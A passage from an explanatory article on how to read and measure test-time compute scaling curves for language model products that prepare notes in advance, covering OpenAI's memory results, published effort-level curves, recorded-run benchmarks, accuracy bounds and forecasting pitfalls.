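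According to DEV Community's transcription of OpenAI's charts, factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Scores on the other two tests rose from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for questions that depend on time.

| Entry | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Claim | Product: better memory for Plus and Pro users |
| Versions compared | Three memory systems, from 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
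| Model that answered | Not stated |
| Questions | Three types described, number not stated |
| Amount of chat history, and time before the question | Not stated |
| Idle compute | No amount; about five times less to serve free users |
| Live compute and wait | Not stated |
| Factual recall | 41.5%, 67.9% and 82.8% |
| Margin of error | Not stated |
| Baseline with the same total compute | None reported |

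The full 41-point rise in recall from 2024 to 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 200 independent questions per system, its margin of error would be about 9 points. The gain from 2025 to 2026 is 15 points, the same as B's lead. Its margin of error would be about 8 points if the questions were independent, but about 14 if the test asked ten questions for each of 20 users and results for the same user had a correlation of 0.2.

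The missing model name matters more, because readers can't attribute the whole improvement to the memory system without knowing that OpenAI used one model throughout. If it tested each memory system with the model that ChatGPT used that year, some of the improvement came from better models.

The two headline figures also describe different groups of users. The scores are for Plus and Pro users, while the fivefold cut is in the computation needed to serve dreaming to free users. Together, they don't show that ChatGPT now remembers twice as much for a fifth of the computation. OpenAI said the free version meets its quality bar but gave no separate scores for it. It also said the savings allowed it to increase memory capacity for paying users, so the computation for those users may have fallen by less or even risen.

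OpenAI's claim that memory improved is plausible on this evidence, but the results don't show whether dreaming was the best use of the computation. To test that, OpenAI could run the same model on the raw conversations, without dreaming, and let it use as many extra live tokens as dreaming used per question. Dreaming would probably do best for people who use ChatGPT many times a day. For someone who asks one question a month, searching the old conversations when the question arrives might work just as well and use less computation.

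## Use published test-time scaling curves for a system that prepares

A buyer who can't test Product B may find a published scaling curve for the model inside it. At 2,000 tokens the curve shows 60%, which underestimates B by 15 points. The curve may be accurate, but it describes a system that starts without preparation, takes one question at a time, and uses extra compute in a stated way. B prepares notes on each contract in advance and uses them for every question about it.

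### How researchers drew the early curves

Some of the best-known early curves come from *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 model 500 competition math problems and measured compute in generations (complete attempts at an answer), up to 256 per problem. In one method, the model wrote many separate answers and a trained checker chose the best. Other methods had the model build solutions step by step, keeping only the most promising beginnings, or revise one answer repeatedly. Each method gave a different curve, and step-by-step search did much better than separate answers at small budgets but often worse at large ones.

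The researchers then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty and used the best method for each level. This did as well as separate answers with as few as a quarter of the generations, for example 64 instead of 256. But to judge how hard a problem was, they had the model attempt it 2,048 times, eight times the largest budget on the graph. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they left those attempts out of the curve to keep the analysis simple. To get the fourfold reduction, a company would first need a way to judge difficulty with less compute.

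OpenAI made such curves famous later that year with its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, the high-school math competition, against training compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, which use a logarithmic scale for compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the relationship with test-time compute as log-linear, like Product A's steady gain of 6.5 points per doubling.

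How a system uses extra compute matters as much as the amount. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one answer per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. A reader who knows only that o1 wrote 1,000 answers can't predict its score.

*SETS* (2025) gives explicit steps for drawing a scaling curve. At each level of token use, the tester tries every available setting, plots the best score against the average number of tokens per question, and joins neighbouring points with lines. The budget shown is therefore an average, not a limit, and nobody has measured the accuracy between the points. The curve will also be somewhat too high if the tester chooses the settings on the same questions used for scoring. Snell and colleagues avoided this by choosing methods on one half of the questions and scoring them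 on the other.

Changing the horizontal axis from tokens to response time can change which method looks better. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among several fixed-length answers. The long chain used tokens more efficiently, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because hardware can generate several answers at once. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises research on test-time scaling for optimising compute instead of the performance of the whole system. Neither axis shows Product B's overnight work.

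### How testers draw curves by effort level

Developers now sell models with effort settings, and most current curves connect the scores at those settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels, from low to max, on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Output rose 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, while the score rose from 58 to 66, a little over two points per doubling of output. The last step, from "xhigh" to "max", raised the score by one point and the cost by $1.04 per task.

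Eight days later, Artificial Analysis published a similar comparison, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra cost between $0.82 and $3.26 per task, depending on effort. At max effort it tied with Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable 5.1's 78,000. Both models scored 53, but Fable 5.1 had scored 66 at the same effort in the earlier article. The two sets of scores are therefore on different scales, and plotting them on one graph would wrongly suggest that Fable 5.1 had become much worse.

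According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort controls how much work the model does on a request overall, not just how long it thinks. A point on an effort curve shows how many tokens the model used at that setting, which is not the same as a live budget. Under a strict limit of the same size, the model might do worse because the limit would cut off its longest answers.

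Developers publish their own test-time scaling curves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots scores at different effort settings against cost per task. According to a footnote, Anthropic ran one coding benchmark itself, averaged five attempts per task, and let an older model take over when safety filters blocked the newer one. claudefa.st's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same kind of chart for Fable 5.1, with cost on a logarithmic axis.

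The headline score in a launch announcement is usually from the top of the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports each model's highest score at any effort and warns that results in ChatGPT may differ slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores at the highest available effort unless labeled otherwise. Astra's default effort is medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so customers who don't change the setting shouldn't expect the headline score.

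These curves have no axis for idle compute, and most readers will reasonably take them as cold starts. Some new tests give models a prepared start instead. In AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, each model practises a task with a simulated robot five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. The scored attempts then take place in ten new scenes, so the scores are not comparable with a cold-start curve.

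Software that carries work forward can also make it hard to separate one question from the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar games, using software that preserved its reasoning between requests so that it could reuse earlier work. A tester who counted each request as a separate question would miss the computation from earlier requests.

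### When a curve comes from recorded runs

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 406 tasks from simulated organisations and derives the results at smaller budgets from a single run of each task. Each task comes with about 45 files on average, and each attempt begins in a fresh workspace. The curves therefore describe a system that has not prepared, although in a real office many of the files would have been available long before the request.

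The agents could take up to 48 turns, where a turn is one response from the model and may include several tool calls. Wei and colleagues calculated scores at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns by counting the final grade of every run that had ended by that point and giving all the others zero. They did not rerun any task with a shorter limit or grade unfinished work.

A curve made this way can never fall, because a larger budget only adds finished runs. It may also be much too low at small budgets. Suppose a tester runs Product A with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and it never finishes a question in fewer than 3,000. The recorded curve would show 0% at 2,000 tokens, but A would score 60% if its limit were actually 2,000, because it would answer sooner. Comparing B with the recorded curve would greatly overstate what preparation had saved.

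Recorded runs work better when a task has a clear moment of success, such as when an agent finds the hidden password in a hacking puzzle. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity curves benefit from this. When a system answers a question about a contract, it decides for itself when to stop, so the tester needs a separate run at each limit.

The rule that unfinished work scores zero also hides any harm from working longer on a task, so that harm can only show up when comparing effort settings. On OfficeTown, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 16.5% of tasks at low effort and 13.5% at high effort. Grading errors caused 34 tasks to score zero at low effort and 4 at high effort, so they can't explain why low effort did better. The gap is only about 12 tasks, however, and could be due to chance.

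The software around the model made a larger difference. With the same model and effort setting, three agent frameworks scored 61.9%, 48.6% and 40.7% on a measure that gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues also warn that runs with the same number of turns can differ in tokens and cost. A curve for B's model in another company's software is therefore a poor guide to B, even before accounting for preparation.

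### Three mistakes in reading a curve

The simplest mistake is to read B's accuracy off the curve at its live budget, which gives 60% instead of 75%. The reverse mistake is to plot B's 75% at 2,000 tokens and assume that B will keep gaining 6.5 points per doubling, which predicts 94.5% at 16,000 tokens. In the grid of invented scores, B reaches only 79% there because notes and extra thinking partly replace each other.

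The tester should draw a separate curve for each idle budget, as in the rows of the grid, rather than add the idle tokens to the live ones and look up the total on a single curve. As the matched-total comparison of A and B showed, looking up the total gives 82.5% for one question per contract, which is too high for B, and 66.5% for ten, which is too low. One curve is not enough because the system wrote its idle tokens without knowing the question, and because several questions can share them.

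The third mistake is to assume that a saving on one task applies to another. Lin and colleagues found that preparation cut live tokens about fivefold on math problems but at most 1.5-fold on code. The factor depends on the questions, the idle budget and the accuracy level at which the tester measures it. Lin and colleagues also suggest that ordinary test-time compute may be better when the context gives little clue to the question. Even without preparation, there is no general scaling law. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) explains that methods differ too much, and that results also depend on question difficulty, feedback accuracy and text-generation settings.

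### Bounds on what preparation can add

A cold-start curve can still limit the range in which a prepared score should fall. Let C(x) be the best accuracy that any method could achieve with a given model, from a cold start with x tokens. Let P(S, b) be the best accuracy with S idle tokens before the question and b live tokens after it. Assume that the tools and information are the same in both cases, and that the system still has the original context when it answers. Then

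C(b) ≤ P(S, b) ≤ C(S + b)

The right-hand side holds because a system that already has the question can ignore it while spending its first S tokens writing the same notes as the prepared system, then use the remaining b tokens to answer from them. Its best possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as the prepared system's, and could be higher because knowing the question lets it skip irrelevant clauses.

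The left-hand side holds because a prepared system can discard its notes. It then has the same contract, question and b live tokens as in a cold start.

For B, S is 20,000 and b is 2,000. If A's measured curve approximates C well, the bounds are 60% and 82.5%, and B's score of 75% lies between them. B gained 15 points over the lower bound, two-thirds of the 22.5 points the same tokens could have added if B had known the question from the start.

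The upper bound allows S + b tokens for each question. With ten questions per contract, that comes to 220,000 tokens, while B uses only 40,000. B can therefore beat A at equal total compute without exceeding the bound.

Real systems can fall below the lower bound because they don't reliably ignore bad notes. *IdleSpec* described agents that copied wrong guesses from their notes into their answers. The bound also fails if the notes replace the document, as they did in the math experiments, because the system can't look up a clause missing from the notes. In the invented grid, B scores 78% with 80,000 idle and 16,000 live tokens, but 79.5% with no preparation.

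The upper bound can fail because a measured curve shows what one method achieved, not the best that any method could do. More computation sometimes makes answers worse. When Snell and colleagues had their model revise its answers, about 38% of correct answers became incorrect without a way to select the best version. Step-by-step search also lost accuracy on easy problems as the budget grew, apparently because it found wrong solutions that the checker rated highly. Higher effort can also cost more and perform worse in current models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. If A's curve flattened at 74%, B's 75% would exceed the bound without any error in the test.

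However, a score far above the upper bound is worth investigating, because web results or the test questions may have ended up in the notes. That would break the assumption that both cases involve the same information.

### Measure the equivalent live budget

The bounds for B are too far apart to be much use to a buyer. A more useful figure is the equivalent live budget, which is the cold-start budget that gives the same accuracy as the prepared system. No standard defines this measure, so the procedure here is a proposal.

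1. Run the product from a cold start at several live budgets, with a real limit each time. If preparation can't be turned off, use the same model with tools and instructions as similar as possible.
2. Run it from a prepared start on the same questions, with one fixed idle budget and several live budgets.
3. For each prepared score, find the two cold-start scores on either side of it and estimate the budget between them.
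4. Report a range for each estimate, and state the idle budget beside it.

For the third step, suppose the cold-start accuracies are a₁ at x₁ tokens and a₂ at x₂, and the prepared accuracy a lies between them. A straight line on a logarithmic axis gives

x = x₁ × (x₂/x₁)^((a − a₁)/(a₂ − a₁))

B's 75% falls between the cold-start scores of 73% at 8,000 tokens and 79.5% at 16,000. The formula gives about 9,900 tokens, roughly five times B's live budget. The table repeats the calculation for the other scores in the grid with 20,000 idle tokens.

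| B's live budget | B's accuracy | Equivalent live budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 75% | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 77% | 12,300 | 3.1 |
| 8,000 | 78% | 13,600 | 1.7 |
| 16,000 | 79% | 15,200 | 0.95 |

A developer who advertised only the first row could truthfully claim a fivefold saving. A customer who normally lets the product use 8,000 tokens would save much less, and one who allows 16,000 would save nothing.

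The range matters because a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in tokens. In the disclosure form, B's 15-point lead had a margin of 9 points, so the lead could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. That puts B's accuracy between 66% and 84% on A's curve. An accuracy of 66% gives an equivalent budget of about 3,800 tokens, but 84% is beyond the last measured point. With only 40 contracts, the tester can say only that the ratio is probably at least 2 and could exceed 8. Testing about five times as many contracts would cut the margin to 4 points and narrow the range to 6,500 to 15,200 tokens.

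When a prepared score is higher than every cold-start score, the tester should report "more than 16,000 tokens" and not extend the line. The curve might flatten just past the last point, in which case no live budget would match the prepared score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes scaling laws in general as regularities measured in one controlled family of experiments, not universal laws. If the curve rises and then falls, it may pass through the same accuracy twice. The tester should then use the smaller budget, because a sensible user would not choose the larger one.

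A published curve can help the tester decide which budgets to try, but the tester shouldn't take the cold-start scores from it. The curve will usually be based on different questions and different software, and its points will often correspond to effort settings instead of token limits.

### The trade between training and test-time compute

Before anyone measured idle-time compute, researchers studied how far extra training can replace work after the question arrives.

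Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many programs to play the board game Hex. Ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of roughly ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rough estimate for language models is a factor of about 25. The two figures come from very different systems, and neither measures how much test-time compute a system saves by preparing notes about a contract.

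Snell and colleagues showed that the exchange also depends on how much people use the model. They compared a small model that could think for longer with one about 14 times larger that answered at once. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and the same training data, then for equal total compute the small model can multiply its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens used in training. For M = 14, the multiplier is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79, and 16 when R is 22. A heavily used small model has less to spend on each question because the savings from its cheaper training are spread over more tokens. In the experiments, extra thinking tended to win on easier questions and at low values of R. The larger model tended to win on hard questions and at high values of R. Snell and colleagues concluded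 that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Preparation raises R because idle tokens also count as tokens generated in use. With one question per contract, B writes 11 tokens in total for every live token. If an analyst counted only live tokens and found an R of 0.16, the correct R would be 1.76, which reduces the multiplier from 258 to 36. If both models would prepare in the same way, leaving out idle tokens makes the small model look like a better investment than it is.

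Snell and colleagues added training compute only by making the model larger, but a developer can also train on more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes that the classic rules for dividing training compute between model size and data assume a model "trained once and queried once". When users will draw many samples from the model, the best choice shifts towards overtraining, meaning training a smaller model on more data than those rules recommend. A product that writes notes all night also generates many tokens, so its developer has a similar reason to want a model that uses little compute per token.

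The value of idle compute also depends on how predictable the question is from the document, a factor that estimates for training leave out. Lin and colleagues leave the best division between idle and live compute to future research.

### Forecasts built on cold-start curves

Forecasters who extend a trend in scores at a fixed live budget need to know whether every score had the same starting state. Suppose the best cold-start score at 2,000 tokens was 50% in 2024, 55% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, but someone enters B's prepared score of 75% for 2026. The yearly gain then appears to rise from 5 points to 20, and extending it gives 95% for 2027. But most of the 20-point gain came from adding preparation, which is a one-time change. In the grid, raising B's idle budget from 20,000 to 80,000 tokens adds only one point.

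A forecast based only on cold starts has the opposite problem, because it underestimates what products can do. At 5 points a year, the invented trend would reach 70% in 2028, but customers of B already get 75% in 2026. The error should be smaller at large live budgets, where preparation adds little. A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping separate series for cold and prepared starts and recording the idle budget for each prepared score.

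Forecasts of performance at small live budgets can be wrong even when the system prepares nothing in advance. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could handle tasks that take a person 7 minutes by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, was already at about 30 minutes. The tasks were self-contained puzzles and questions, so notes written in advance don't explain the jump. Apparently, the model did some of the reasoning internally that had once taken live tokens, and token counts don't include internal reasoning.

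Forecasts of computing demand need to include idle tokens too. An estimate of B's use based on its live tokens alone would be too low by a factor of 11 if customers asked one question per contract, and by a factor of 2 if they asked ten.
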